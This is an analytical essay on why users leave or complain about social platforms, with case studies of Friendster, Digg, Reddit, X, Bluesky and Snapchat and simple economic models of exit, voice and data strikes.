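Network effects keep people on a platform until enough others leave, and then each departure gives those who remain another reason to go. *Social Resilience in Online Communities* (Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2013) models this process and applies it to Friendster, one of the first large social networks, which opened in 2002 and stopped being a social network in 2011.

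In one model, membership places a burden c on each user, and each friend on the site brings a benefit b. A user stays only if they have more than c ÷ b friends there. If the burden is 6 and each friend is worth 2, a user needs at least four friends. When a redesign makes the site more annoying, c rises, and the users with the fewest friends leave. Some of their friends then have too few friends left and leave too, and this continues until everyone still on the site has enough friends there.

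Garcia and colleagues illustrate how departures can cause more departures with a small network in which people need at least three friends to stay. When everyone who starts with fewer leaves, nine people remain. But some of the nine now have too few friends and leave too, and the departures continue until only four people are left. A person with hundreds of friends can also be at risk of leaving if most of those friends have few other ties to the site and would leave at the first disturbance.

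Friendster changed its interface in 2009, while it was having technical problems and Facebook was growing fast. Garcia and colleagues estimate that it had about 58 million active users when its collapse began, and it reportedly had 10 million by June 2010. They had no record of who was active in between, so they used the number of Google searches for the site instead. Their model closely reproduced the decline when they assumed that the number of friends a user needed in order to stay rose steadily from 3 to 67 in under a year.

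In the model, a cascade stops by itself, because each time membership becomes less worthwhile, the people who depended on the lost ties leave and a smaller, more tightly connected group remains. One bad redesign would have driven away a layer of Friendster's users, and then the losses would have stopped. For the site to empty, conditions had to keep getting worse month after month, whether because of its own faults or because Facebook kept improving. The model's good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the researchers chose the rate of decline to match the start and end points.

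Friendster was not unusually fragile. Garcia and colleagues compared its friendship network with those of four other sites and found that Facebook and LiveJournal, both successful at the time, would have lost 80% of their users once people needed about ten friends to stay. Friendster would have lost that share only once people needed more than 60. The Facebook data covered only a sample of users and may understate that network's strength, but the comparison does not support the idea that a dense network protects a platform from its own mistakes. A dense network can delay the first departures without preventing a collapse.

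### Digg in 2010 and Reddit in 2023

Digg is the best-known case of users leaving together over a change in what a site showed them. Members submitted links to news stories and voted them up or down, and the votes helped decide which ones reached the front page. In August 2010 the company released a redesign that removed the button for voting stories down, let publishers submit their own stories automatically and gave more prominence to accounts a member followed. Members protested by voting links to Reddit, a similar site, onto Digg's front page, and many moved to Reddit. Digg restored some of the old features, but its audience kept shrinking, and in 2012 its owners sold what was left for a small sum.

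The worked example suggests why Digg's users could leave more easily than most. They came for links and for comments by strangers, and Reddit had plenty of both, so few of them were leaving friends behind and n in the formula was small. Anyone could read Reddit without an account, which kept m low. The protest also helped people coordinate, because everybody who opened Digg that week could see where the others were going. Besides the redesign, the new site's technical failures and Reddit's existing growth also contributed to the move.

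Reddit users threatened to leave in 2023 over a change unrelated to ranking. In April the company announced that it would charge outside developers for the API their apps used to fetch posts. Developers of popular apps such as Apollo, which had about 900,000 daily users, could not afford the price. In June, moderators closed many Reddit communities in protest. Reddit kept the charges, and the apps shut down on 1 July.

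In *Reddit Rehab*, Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025) followed 9,125 people who had posted in the communities devoted to six of these apps. The average number active each day fell by 22% between the four months before the protests and the four months after the shutdown. Their comments fell by only 16%, so the people who left had commented less than those who stayed. On 30 June, 331 of the users made their last comment, compared with about six on an ordinary day.

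The researchers also identified users who had publicly threatened to quit if their app closed. Daily activity in that group fell by 45%, a high rate for threats made in anger, which means many of the threats were credible. The group was small, though, with about 75 people active on an average day before the protests. Some of the decline would also have happened anyway, since each day a few people stop commenting for unrelated reasons.

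Waltenberger and colleagues found no measurable effect on Reddit as a whole. The ten large communities that the apps' users liked best averaged about 127,200 active people a day before and 126,700 after, a difference well within normal variation. There was no cascade of departures either. Lemmy, a small rival, grew from about 1,400 active users in June to 69,000 in July, then dropped to around 32,000 within months.

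This case differs from Digg in two ways. Most people who lost their app could carry on in Reddit's own app, with the same communities and conversations, so accepting the change was much easier than moving to another site. The company also had little reason to fear their departure. The outside apps did not show Reddit's advertisements, so it lost no advertising income when one of their users quit and gained some when one switched to the official app. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate the gain at 16 to 18 million dollars a year. In the game of Clark, Golder and Golder, L was far below 1 for these users, so even a threat to leave that nearly half of them meant seriously could not change the company's decision. The study ended in November 2023 and covered only people who post, so it would have missed a slower loss of users or a change among people who only read.

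### From Twitter to Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky

In the two years after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, many dissatisfied users opened accounts on Mastodon (a network of independently run servers), Meta's Threads, or Bluesky. Hardly any had to give up Twitter to do so. Using several competing platforms at once is called multi-homing, and it changes the calculation in the worked example.

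Suppose a user there opens an account on the rival, keeps the old one and divides her time equally between them. She can still reach everyone, the average quality of what she sees is 1.5, and opening the new account lowers her payoff by 0.5. She gets 1.5 + 4 − 0.5 = 5, the same as if she had kept only the old account. Once a few of her contacts quit the old platform altogether, she does better with both accounts than with only the old one. But she gains by closing the old account only when she can reach more than 87.5% of her contacts on the rival, twice the tipping share for people who have to choose one platform. If multi-homing is possible, many people should open a second account and few should close the first.

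In two studies, most Twitter users who joined rival platforms did not leave Twitter. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) covers about 2,000 Twitter users who joined Mastodon. Of these, 98.5% posted on Twitter in the 30 days before joining and 99.1% in the 30 days after. In *User Migration across Multiple Social Media Platforms* (2023), Jeong, Nirmal and colleagues identified 14,270 Twitter users who had accounts on Mastodon, Bluesky or Threads in July and August 2023. By 27 August, fewer than 2% of these users' Twitter accounts had been deleted or suspended. The researchers found these people through their Twitter profiles, so the sample missed anyone who had already left completely, and the true share of full departures must be somewhat higher.

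Many of those who tried a new platform soon went back. Threads opened on 5 July 2023, and Jeong and colleagues saw activity there rise for about a week among the users they studied, then fall. After 18 July, the number of people who had joined Bluesky and posted only there began to drop, while more used both platforms or posted only on Twitter. Mastodon's users changed their habits little in those weeks, probably because most had made their decision after Musk's takeover the year before. The study followed people for eight weeks, which is too short to tell whether those who returned stayed for good.

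The largest count of individual moves, *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (Quelle, Denker and colleagues, 2025), matched 276,431 scholars on Twitter with a complete list of Bluesky accounts. By December 2024, 18% of them had opened a Bluesky account, as had 27% of those who had used Twitter since the start of 2024. The rate ranged from 13% in medicine and health to 31% in the arts and humanities. By early 2025, 18.6% of the scholars who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who had not. Those who joined Bluesky but kept X were less likely to be inactive on X (17.9%) than those who had never joined Bluesky (31.4%).

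These rates imply that out of every 1,000 scholars, about 180 joined Bluesky, and about 33 of those deleted X. Another 94 or so deleted X without joining Bluesky. So roughly three in four of the scholars who closed their X accounts had not moved to its expected replacement. Some may have gone to Threads or Mastodon, and others may have lost interest in this kind of site, or in an account they had long neglected.

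Quelle and colleagues also tested how moves spread from person to person. Friends often join a platform at the same time because they are alike or have read the same news, so a simple comparison exaggerates their effect on one another, in this case roughly tenfold. To avoid this, the researchers matched each scholar with similar ones whose contacts had not yet moved. They also studied the aftermath of a Brazilian court's suspension of X in the country on 30 August 2024. About 7% of the Brazilian scholars joined Bluesky within 30 days, and the researchers compared scholars in other countries who had many Brazilian contacts with those who had few or none.

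Quelle and colleagues found that a scholar's chance of joining the new platform about doubled within a day of a contact's move and returned to normal within a week. One contact was usually enough. If people had been waiting for a large share of their contacts to go first, as in the first version of the worked example, it should have taken several moves. They explain this by multi-homing, or keeping accounts on both platforms. A scholar who keeps the old account doesn't have to wait for anyone, and can treat the new one as insurance against what the old platform's owner does next.

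Scholars with the most followers and posts on Twitter were more likely to open a Bluesky account. They resemble Hirschman's connoisseurs, who are the first to go when quality falls, but most of the scholars did not go. The scholars are also unusual in having public careers and mostly left-of-centre politics, and they joined Bluesky earlier than the general public.

Account growth on the new platforms is a limited measure of how many users have moved to them. Bluesky grew from 3 million accounts when it opened to the public in February 2024 to 25.9 million in December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). But *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) reports that an average of 2.4 million people were active there each day that month, about a tenth of those registered.

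An unused account on a rival platform still makes it easier to leave. In the worked example, a person who has already set up on the rival no longer faces the 0.5 setup cost, so she needs only 37.5% of her contacts there to switch completely, rather than 44%. After a wave of sign-ups, the next unpopular change can therefore start a mass departure more easily, even if most of the new accounts are dormant. Quelle and colleagues found that scholars who quickly reconnected with their old contacts on Bluesky stayed longer and were more active, so the value of an unused account depends on how easily people can rebuild their networks.

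### Using the platform less

Most dissatisfied users choose partial exit, keeping their accounts but using the platform less. They can do this without anyone else's agreement, since a person who halves her time on a platform can still reach everybody there.

Partial exit can differ greatly depending on which rival users join. Jeong and colleagues collected about 285,000 Bluesky posts and 98,000 Twitter posts from users who had joined Bluesky, so Twitter had lost most of these users' writing during the study period while keeping their accounts. Users who had joined Threads wrote about 67,000 posts on Twitter and only 10,000 on Threads. The researchers had to collect the Threads posts by hand from its website, which may have lowered that number, but the gap is large.

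Changes other than ranking can have the same effect. In October 2024, X announced that it would allow itself to train AI models on users' posts. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media Users Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), a master's thesis, reports that engagement then fell in the communities studied and that more people said they meant to leave. The American presidential election came in the middle of that period, so the cause is hard to isolate. The Reddit study also shows that even people who announce they are leaving often stay.

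A company can profit from a ranking change even if users respond by spending less time on its app. Suppose a new ranking raises what the app earns from each hour of use by a fifth, but users dislike it enough to cut their time by a tenth. The app's income is then 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times what it was, a gain of 8%. Users would have to cut their time by more than a sixth before the change lost money and gave the company a financial reason to reverse it.

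The calculation leaves out the contributions lost when users cut back. Someone who only reads can read less without affecting others, but someone who posts half as much makes the platform less interesting for friends. In Garcia and colleagues' model, this lowers b, the benefit a user gets from each friend. Suppose a user needs a total benefit above 6 to stay. If b is 2, the user needs more than three friends. If all the friends post half as often, b falls to 1 and the user needs more than six. A user with five friends would then leave, even though none of the five has closed an account.

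## Complaining: how user voice reaches the people who set the ranking

When people use an app less, the company sees the drop but not the reason for it. Suppose time spent on a photo app falls by 2% in a month when the company changed the ranking, added advertisements and had two days of technical trouble, while a rival launched a video feature. Any of these could explain the drop. The company can narrow down the cause with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. If users with the new ranking write 3% fewer replies, the company knows that the ranking caused the difference, but not what users disliked about it. A user who writes "I don't recognise anyone in my replies any more" gives the company that reason.

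### Information and threat

Complaints can change a company's decision when managers learn something new from them or come to think that ignoring the people complaining would do the company more harm.

Suppose a company expects a ranking change to earn it 2 million dollars a month. Users complain that posts from close friends have vanished, engineers find a fault, and the repaired version earns 3 million. The company makes the repair whether or not anyone would have left. Now suppose nothing is broken and the company knew beforehand what users would dislike. It estimates a 5% chance that a group worth 20 million a month will leave, an expected loss of 1 million, so it keeps the change. After a large protest it raises its estimate to 15%. The expected loss is now 3 million, more than the change earns, so the company withdraws it.

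A complaint that tells the company about a problem is as useful from someone who would never leave as from someone about to, and a single clear report can be enough. A complaint that works as a threat needs many users behind it who could credibly leave, or outsiders such as advertisers who might act on it. People with nowhere else to go can therefore get a fault repaired more easily than they can get a profitable change reversed. The same angry post may both inform and threaten, so observers often can't tell which effect mattered, but the concession's effect on the business is a clue. The company had its own reason to make a concession that raises use of the app once it knew what was wrong, whereas one that loses the company money is more likely a response to pressure.

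### Affective and effective voice

Neither effect obliges a company to do anything. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) divides voice by whether it is binding. Affective voice, such as a debate, expresses feelings and tries to move or persuade other people. Effective voice, such as a vote, produces a binding result through a process that everyone can see.

Almost everything a social platform offers its users is affective, meaning that it lets them express a view without obliging the company to act on it. A petition puts no duty on the company, however many people sign it, but on CONSUL, the city of Madrid's online platform for proposals, the council must consider any proposal that 1% of the population supports. Frey and Schneider are particularly wary of "like" and "mute" buttons, which feel like decisions but change only what the person pressing them sees. They compare these buttons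 to pressure valves, because a user who has muted an annoying account has less reason to ask for a different rule.

Companies may share so little control for several reasons. Since the early days of online networks, software has given administrators the power to silence or remove other people. Designers seem to think they don't need anything more participatory to attract or keep users, and lock-in may already keep them. The company may even benefit when a person quits one community on its platform in disgust, because it can use the departure to refine its advertising profile of that person.

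Users have sometimes won major concessions without any binding procedure. In 2015 Reddit's moderators rebelled against the company's management, and the chief executive lost her job. The moderators had leverage because they controlled the communities and could close them. But they gained no formal say over later decisions, and when moderators closed communities again in 2023 over the charges for outside apps, the protest failed.

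Facebook experimented with binding votes. In February 2009 it changed its terms of service, and users protested that the new wording seemed to give the company permanent rights over their posts. Facebook restored the old terms and promised to hold a vote on any future policy proposal that drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part.

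The first vote, in April 2009, needed about 60 million participants to be binding. According to Frey and Schneider, only about 600,000 people voted, or 0.3% of active users. Most voters preferred the new documents, and Facebook adopted them. Another vote in June 2012 drew about 340,000 people. That November, Facebook proposed abolishing the votes, along with other policy changes, and argued that the comment rule encouraged quantity over quality. Enough people commented to force one last vote, in which about 670,000 people took part and 88% opposed the changes. Facebook by then had more than a billion users, so a binding result needed some 300 million votes. The company treated the result as advice and abolished the votes.

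The 30% threshold made the votes advisory in practice, though they were officially binding. But turnout was also far below Madrid's 1% threshold, which would have required 2 million votes in 2009 and 10 million in December 2012. Frey and Schneider suggest that people may have been lazy, unaware, bored by terms of service, or unhappy with both options. A high threshold also discourages voting, since people gain nothing by voting if they expect almost nobody else to. And Facebook asked users to vote only on legal and privacy documents, never on how it ranked the feed, so the low turnout is weak evidence about how many people would vote on ranking.

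### X's ranking dispute in 2026

X is a useful test of what voice does because in 2026 it accepted some complaints about its ranking and rejected others. Around 9 January, cryptocurrency posters who call themselves Crypto Twitter began to complain that their posts were reaching hardly anyone. U.Today's *Is X Banning Crypto Posts?* reported that explanatory threads and price charts often stopped at 300 to 800 views.

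At the same time, bots were flooding the site. The head of CryptoQuant, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency data, counted 7.75 million crypto posts on 9 January and thought the flood had led the ranking system to treat the whole subject as spam. U.Today attributed the lost reach to a December 2025 update against spam and bots. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed crypto enthusiasts, arguing that the average person sees only 20 to 30 posts a day and that their hundreds of "gm" ("good morning") replies were using up those places.

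According to Protos' *Crypto Twitter says Nikita Bier killed X — and ‘gm’*, Bier answered complaints and then deleted many of his answers, so users shared screenshots of them. Elon Musk promised to publish the ranking code to show what had changed. Within days Bier withdrew the change, as Protos' *Was X shadow ban holding the price of BTC back?* reported, and X published the code. X may have yielded to pressure, since it quickly dropped a change it had just defended. But if the system had mistaken real people for bots, X also learned from the protest about an error it would have wanted to correct. The published accounts don't settle which happened.

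Another complaint about the same ranking failed. In April the statistician Nate Silver argued that X favoured right-leaning accounts and pushed poor material to the top. Protos' *Nate Silver says X is rigged* reports that Bier called his data inaccurate and said that a *New York Times* post Silver had cited ranked low because only 0.1% of users could read past the paywall. Silver answered that the results came from deliberate choices by Bier's team, and Musk insulted him. If Silver was right, he was telling the company about its own decisions and gave it no reason to reverse them.

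The next round began in late June, when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that X had become more aggressive than ever and that the algorithm encouraged this. Musk replied that the algorithm needed a complete overhaul. According to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026), Bier conceded that X was showing fewer posts from friends of friends and said he would pass the criticism on to the algorithm team. He said X should show posts that preserve long-term relationships and not optimise only for consumption. He also showed a prototype that lets people describe the feed they want in plain language.

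Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) dates Bier's announcement of a "small tweak" to 13 July. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, he said X had noticed that the algorithm lacked data on mutuals (people who follow each other). As a result, he said, friends had appeared less often in the replies to a person's posts, and the replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". He wrote that the fix would also help groups form around shared interests, which many people had asked for.

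X tested the fix from a Friday and released it late the following Monday. Crypto users were delighted, and some saw accounts they hadn't come across for years. According to results Bier published, listed in Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back*, replies rose by 3.15%, original posts by 1.8% and the reach of small accounts by 1.19%. At that rate, someone who writes one reply a day would write 11 or 12 more in a year. Bier also told a user that people were sending double the average number of posts and replies, which must be a different measurement, perhaps of one busy day or one group of users. All the figures come from the company, and a test over a single weekend is weak evidence of whether the increase lasted.

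The July fix looks much more like a response to information than to a threat. Users had complained that strangers had replaced their friends, and X fixed that problem. The fix raised use of the site, so X gave up nothing by making it. Crypto users had also shown little sign of leaving, since they had complained for six months and were still on the site to celebrate the fix.

Complaints may also have played no part. Bier wrote that X had noticed the missing data, and its engineers might have found the gap in their own code or tests. Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)*, a blog post that draws on Stevie Bonifield's reporting, notes that Bier didn't explain how the data went missing. X may have lost it when it replaced its engineers' hand-written rules with an AI model. Musk had said that AI alone had driven the feed since November, and Social Media Today's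 *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* describes a system that predicts a person's interests from the last 128 posts they responded to. A model trained on such behaviour could neglect friends whose posts the person hadn't responded to lately. X hasn't confirmed this explanation.

If the complaints did inform X, it took a long time. One reason is that users could see the symptom but had to guess at the cause. Many crypto users believed that X was deliberately hiding their posts, a practice known as shadowbanning, and a company that rejects such an accusation may not look for the fault behind it. Users may also have been complaining to the wrong person. Bier said in July that he had hardly changed the algorithm since joining X, that xAI was mostly responsible for it, and that the mutuals fix was among the first experiments he had championed. Protos, however, holds him responsible for the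 January change. If Bier is right, he answered users in public but could only pass their complaints to the people who set the ranking.

In August, X addressed the suspicion of hidden limits with an update to its published code that let users check their posts for restrictions (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The ranking's goal changed less. Tom's Guide reported that Musk announced two models in October, one that better predicts how long a person will look at a post and another that searches for posts people read to the end. Viewing time measures consumption, which Bier had said in June should not be the only aim. The protests may have helped restore friends' posts to the feed, but X kept refining its predictions of what would hold people's attention.

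### Complaints to airlines and telephone companies

The X dispute involves one company, so it can't show how complaints vary with people's ability to leave. Gans and colleagues could compare markets in their airline study, because the same airline may run most of the flights in one place and few in another. They used punctuality to measure quality. When it got worse, tweets increased more where the airline operated a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to reply to customers in those markets.

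The second result makes sense if a dominant airline loses more when a customer leaves. Gans and colleagues explain complaints as part of a relational contract, an informal understanding that no court enforces but that lasts because both sides value future dealings. The customer complains before giving up on the airline, and the airline responds to keep the customer. Suppose fixing a complaint costs $50 and the passenger would then take ten more flights with the airline. If competition holds profit to $3 a flight, the airline would spend $50 to save $30. If it dominates the route and earns $12 a flight, it would spend $50 to save $120. A dominant airline can therefore have more reason to respond, as long as the passenger could still fly with someone else or stay at home.

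In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, a study of local telephone service, Beard, Macher and Mayo found that theory alone does not settle whether competition brings more or fewer complaints. Competition should reduce complaints by making it easier to switch, but it may also give people more reason to complain by making companies more attentive. In a large dataset that follows the same units over time, they found considerable support for Hirschman's view that complaints give way to switching as an industry becomes more competitive.

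Together, the two studies suggest that the number of complaints is a poor measure of how unhappy a platform's users are. A dominant platform may receive many complaints because its users feel stuck, while a small one with the same faults may receive few because its unhappy users have left. If complaints fall after a good rival opens, the company may have fixed the problem or may be losing the users who minded it.

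The airlines' readiness to reply is less likely to carry over to free platforms. One user's share of a platform's advertising income would rarely pay for individual attention. Passengers and airlines can also agree on whether a flight was late, but users and platforms would have no such standard for a good feed. And airline passengers complain on a site the airline doesn't own, while people who complain about X usually do it on X. Their posts attract replies, which X's formula weights ten times as heavily as likes, and X can show advertisements to everyone who reads them. An outcry can therefore look like success in X's usage figures. In January the allegation about "gm" alone reached more than 1.5 million viewers.

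### Who complains

The people who complain about a feed are rarely typical of those who use it. Most users post very little. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2019 that a tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. People who post often also have a particular interest in ranking, because it determines the size of their audience. The crypto users who protested in January were mainly angry about lost reach, and companies that sell crypto services, such as Coinbase and MoonPay, joined the celebrations in July. Readers who saw fewer crypto posts in January may have been glad, or may not have noticed.

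Suppose a ranking change affects 1,000 people, of whom 50 post often and the rest mostly read. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Frequent posters | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 950 |
| Dislike the change | 40 | 285 |
| Complain | 20 | 3 |

Frequent posters send 20 of the 23 complaints (87%), although they are 12% of the people who dislike the change. A company that read the complaints would conclude that the problem was reach, but most of the people who dislike the change are readers, who may object to something else. It would also hear nothing from the 675 people who don't mind the change or prefer it.

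This bias matters much less when a complaint reports a fault, such as the data on mutuals that was missing for everybody, than when complainers claim to speak for other users. In December 2012, 88% of voters opposed Facebook's changes, but less than 0.1% of its users voted, and nobody knows how the others would have voted. Companies can also use the bias as an excuse. Bier has defended his decisions by saying that 80% of crypto activity comes from bots, a figure that Protos could not verify. Complainers can also be poor judges of their own behaviour, as in 2006, when Facebook users protested against the new News Feed and then used the site more.

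If Hirschman was right about loyalty, complainers also tend to be more attached to a platform than the people who drift away. Frey and Schneider note his point that voice can create loyalty in turn, since members who have power in an organisation, or think they have it, are likely to grow fond of it. Crypto Twitter fits this description. Its members still use the site's old name, complained for half a year without moving elsewhere, and greeted the July fix as a homecoming. Some of this apparent loyalty may be lock-in, because they had audiences on X that they couldn't take with them. Offering them a rival where all their followers already were could help tell the two apart, since loyal users would hesitate to move and locked-in users would go at once.

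## Why celebrities and creators count for more than ordinary users

Crypto posters complained to X for six months before the company repaired their feeds, and most people who complain about a ranking change get nothing, but a celebrity can worry a company with one post. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, celebrities differ from ordinary users in every quantity that decides the outcome: the platform loses more if they leave (L), they give up less by leaving (E), and complaining takes them less effort (c).

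### What a prominent account is worth

Most people on a social platform supply very little of what others look at. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that about half of American adult TikTok users have never posted a video, and that the quarter who post most produce 98% of the group's public videos. The average user in this group has 36 followers, and 49% have never received a like, according to Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024).

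One in three American adults uses TikTok, so the busiest quarter of its users is still about one adult in twelve, and few of those people are famous. Attention is concentrated on a much smaller share of people than posting is, at least in music streaming. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender from the streaming service Deezer on playlists made by Spotify users, and 80% of its recommendations went to 10% of the artists. They also cite a 2020 report that 90% of streams went to 1% of artists.

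Suppose an app has a million users and earns $1 a month from each. One star's posts take up 2% of all viewing time, which is worth $20,000 a month. If the star left, viewers would fill three quarters of that time with other posts, and the app would lose the remaining $5,000. An ordinary user's departure would cost it $1, or a little more if her friends used the app less as a result. Suppose also that a ranking change brings in $4,000 a month and that the company can reverse it only for everybody. L is then 5,000 ÷ 4,000 = 1.25 for the star and 0.00025 for the ordinary user. The company would give in to the star, but it would give in to ordinary users only if more than 4,000 of them were ready to leave together.

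Whether the company keeps the star depends heavily on how easily other posts can replace the star's. If they could fill nine tenths of the time, the app would lose only $2,000, L would be 0.5 and the company would let the star go. A feed full of recommended content can replace almost anyone, and Axios infers that people find most TikTok videos through the For You page. Individual creators (people who post for an audience, often for income) should therefore have less power on TikTok than on a service where people mainly watch accounts they chose to follow. AI-made posts may weaken creators further.

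A star's departure also gives other people less reason to stay. In the model of Garcia and colleagues, a user with slightly too few friends to make membership worthwhile may stay to watch a star, then leave when the star does. If one in a hundred of a star's million followers is in this position, 10,000 people leave at once, and their friends then have less reason to stay too.

Leaving is easier for the star than for these followers. Many stars already post on several apps, so they have accounts and part of their audience there. Stars also help their followers coordinate. The user in the earlier example had to guess whether 44% of her contacts would move to the rival, but a star's followers all read the same announcement and know that the others have read it. The announcement takes one post, and journalists repeat it for free.

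### Snapchat's redesign in 2018

Snapchat is an app for sending photos and short videos that soon disappear. Its owner, Snap, announced a redesign in November 2017 and released it in January 2018. According to Fortune (2018), the new version separated a user's friends from brands, celebrities and influencers, and moved posts by the people a user often talked to into another part of the app. BBC's *Snapchat petition attracts one million signatures* reports that Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, thought blurring the line between friends and these other accounts had contributed to the rise of fake news.

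Many users found the new layout hard to use, and some disguised their location with VPN apps to keep the old one. A user's short complaint on Twitter on 9 February became the sixth most retweeted post in Twitter's history, with more than 1.4 million retweets, Social Media Today reported. By 22 February a petition to bring back the old design had more than 1.2 million signatures, equal to about 0.6% of the app's 187 million users.

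Kylie Jenner, a reality television star, had 24.5 million Twitter followers and had once been the most viewed person on Snapchat, according to 9to5Google's *Snap loses $1.3B in market value*. She tweeted on 9 February that she didn't know how she felt about Snapchat's new version, and on 21 February she asked whether anyone else had stopped opening the app. Snap's shares fell 7% the next day, cutting its market value by more than $1 billion. The Next Web (2018) doubted that she had caused the fall alone, since the redesign was already driving users away, and 9to5Google called her post only the indirect cause.

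Snap replied on the petition's page that it heard the signers and appreciated their comments (Android Authority, *Snap responds to call for rollback on controversial redesign*, 2018), but it kept the new design. Two months later, on 25 April, Bach reported in *Snapchat Is Redesigning Its Redesign* (2018) that the company appeared to be changing a few things back. On 1 May Snap announced first-quarter revenue of $230.7 million, up 54% from a year earlier but below the $244.5 million analysts had expected, partly because of the redesign.

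On 7 August, Snap reported that its daily users had fallen from 191 million in the first quarter to 188 million in the second. On its call with investors, Snap (2018) attributed the fall mainly to people using the app slightly less often because of the disruption. The exit was partial, since the number of people using the app at least once a month was still growing. It was also modest, as daily users were still 8% above the previous year's level (Vanian, 2018) and revenue had risen by 44%.

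The drop in use probably influenced Snap more than Jenner did. The company left the redesign in place after the petition and her post, and began to undo parts of it only in the spring. Snap published the drop later still, but it could see its own usage every day, so it would have known by April that people were opening the app less. Investors also reacted more to the business than to Jenner. The shares lost 7% after her post and about 17% in after-hours trading on 1 May, when the revenue figures came out. Public shareholders could not have removed Spiegel even after a steep fall, because the shares Snap sold them in 2017 carried no votes.

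The complaints may have mattered because they showed Snap what to fix. Spiegel told investors that Snap had been improving the app in response to feedback and had dealt with the biggest frustrations, according to MacRumors (2018). Jenner's effect is also partly hidden in the usage figures, since people open an app less often when somebody they like to watch stops posting. But more than a million people had objected before she posted, so she publicised their discontent more than she created it.

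### Creators who depend on one platform

Jenner could stop opening Snapchat because she had a large audience elsewhere. Many creators earn most of their income on a single platform and can't take their followers with them. The table compares two creators after a ranking change cuts what each earns on an app by 30%. (The figures are invented.)

| | Earns mostly on this app | Earns on four apps |
|---|---|---|
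| Income from the app before the change | 80 | 25 |
| Income from the app after the change | 56 | 17.5 |
| Extra income elsewhere if she leaves | 20 | 20 |
| E | −1.5 | 0.33 |

E is (20 − 56) ÷ 24 = −1.5 for the dependent creator and (20 − 17.5) ÷ 7.5 = 0.33 for the other. Both would earn the same new income elsewhere, but only the second can credibly threaten to leave. The first is in the same position as the families in the photo app. She may also have to be careful about complaining, because she relies on the company's ranking to reach her audience.

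The singer Taylor Swift won more from a streaming service with one open letter than thousands of musicians did with a joint campaign. More than 28,000 artists signed the "Justice at Spotify" campaign, which the Union of Musicians and Allied Workers launched to win fairer payment and more transparency, but Spotify did not grant its central demand of at least one cent per stream. In June 2015, Apple was about to launch its own streaming service and planned to pay musicians nothing for songs played during the three-month free trial. Swift wrote that she would keep her album *1989* off the service, and within a day Apple agreed to pay. She had taken her music off Spotify the year before, so Apple had good reason to believe her.

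### When creators and viewers want different things

Swift won something that listeners hadn't asked for. They lost nothing, since the trial was free either way, but creators' and viewers' interests can also conflict. A creator wants to reach more people, but a viewer has time for only so many posts, and a creator seeking new followers can take a place in the feed that would have gone to a friend's post.

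Users and celebrities opposed Snapchat's redesign for partly different reasons. Users complained that the app had become hard to use. Social Media Today quoted one celebrity who missed the way followers had "felt like we were friends", which depended on the app mixing celebrities with friends. A user could reasonably have wanted an easier layout and still preferred celebrities in a separate section.

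YouTube's treatment of dislikes comes closer to a case in which viewers lost. In November 2021 the company hid the public dislike count on every video, saying that it wanted to protect creators from organised disliking campaigns and that small creators in particular had reported being targets. Many viewers objected because they had used the count to spot misleading or useless videos, but YouTube kept it hidden. Some well-known creators also opposed the change, and YouTube had its own reasons for wanting less visible disapproval on its site. The company used creators' complaints to justify the change, but it is less clear that those complaints caused it.

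When a company withdraws a change after celebrities object, it is worth checking whether ordinary users objected too. They did in 2018, and again in 2022, when celebrities posted against Instagram's test. But a creator who campaigns for more reach may be speaking only for other creators.

### Withholding data

Ranking models learn from what users do, so a large group of ordinary users could weaken a model by withholding its data. *Data Strikes* (2019), by Vincent, Hecht and Sen, simulated such protests. Boycotters stop using the service, while data strikers keep using it but delete their past data and supply no more, for instance by browsing anonymously. In the game, a data strike works like the lasting damage from a protest, so the strikers don't need another platform to move to.

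The researchers trained a recommender on film ratings from the website MovieLens, with some users' ratings removed, and measured what share of the films people had liked still appeared at the top of their lists. With everyone's data, the share was 77.4%. A boycott by 30% of users cut it to 53.9%, mostly because people who have left see no recommendations. A strike by 30% cut it only to 76.7%.

That loss of 0.7 points was about half of what personalisation added, since showing everyone the films with the best average ratings would have scored only 1.4 points below the full system. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the system's performance to that of a method from 1999. Vincent and colleagues argue that companies earn a great deal from the small margin that personalisation adds, and they cite an estimate that it is worth $1 billion to Netflix.

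The researchers then repeated the experiment with 20 times as many ratings.

| Effect of a strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalisation lost by all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalisation lost by people who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger dataset, the strike barely affected people who kept their data on the site, because they had supplied enough similar ratings to make up for the missing ones. Most of the damage was the strikers' loss of their own personal recommendations. Strikers could still hurt the company, but mainly by accepting worse service themselves, which makes a long strike hard to sustain.

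Strikes did more damage when the strikers had something in common. When half of the women withheld their data, the other women's results got worse by 0.38%, about four times as much as everyone else's. For users under 18, the ratio was nine to one. Strikes by heavy users also did more damage. The tenth of users who rated the most films had supplied about 38% of the ratings, and a strike by half of them did 1.84 times as much damage to the remaining users as a random strike that removed the same number of ratings. Vincent and colleagues warn that a company could run the same simulations to find out which groups it can safely ignore.

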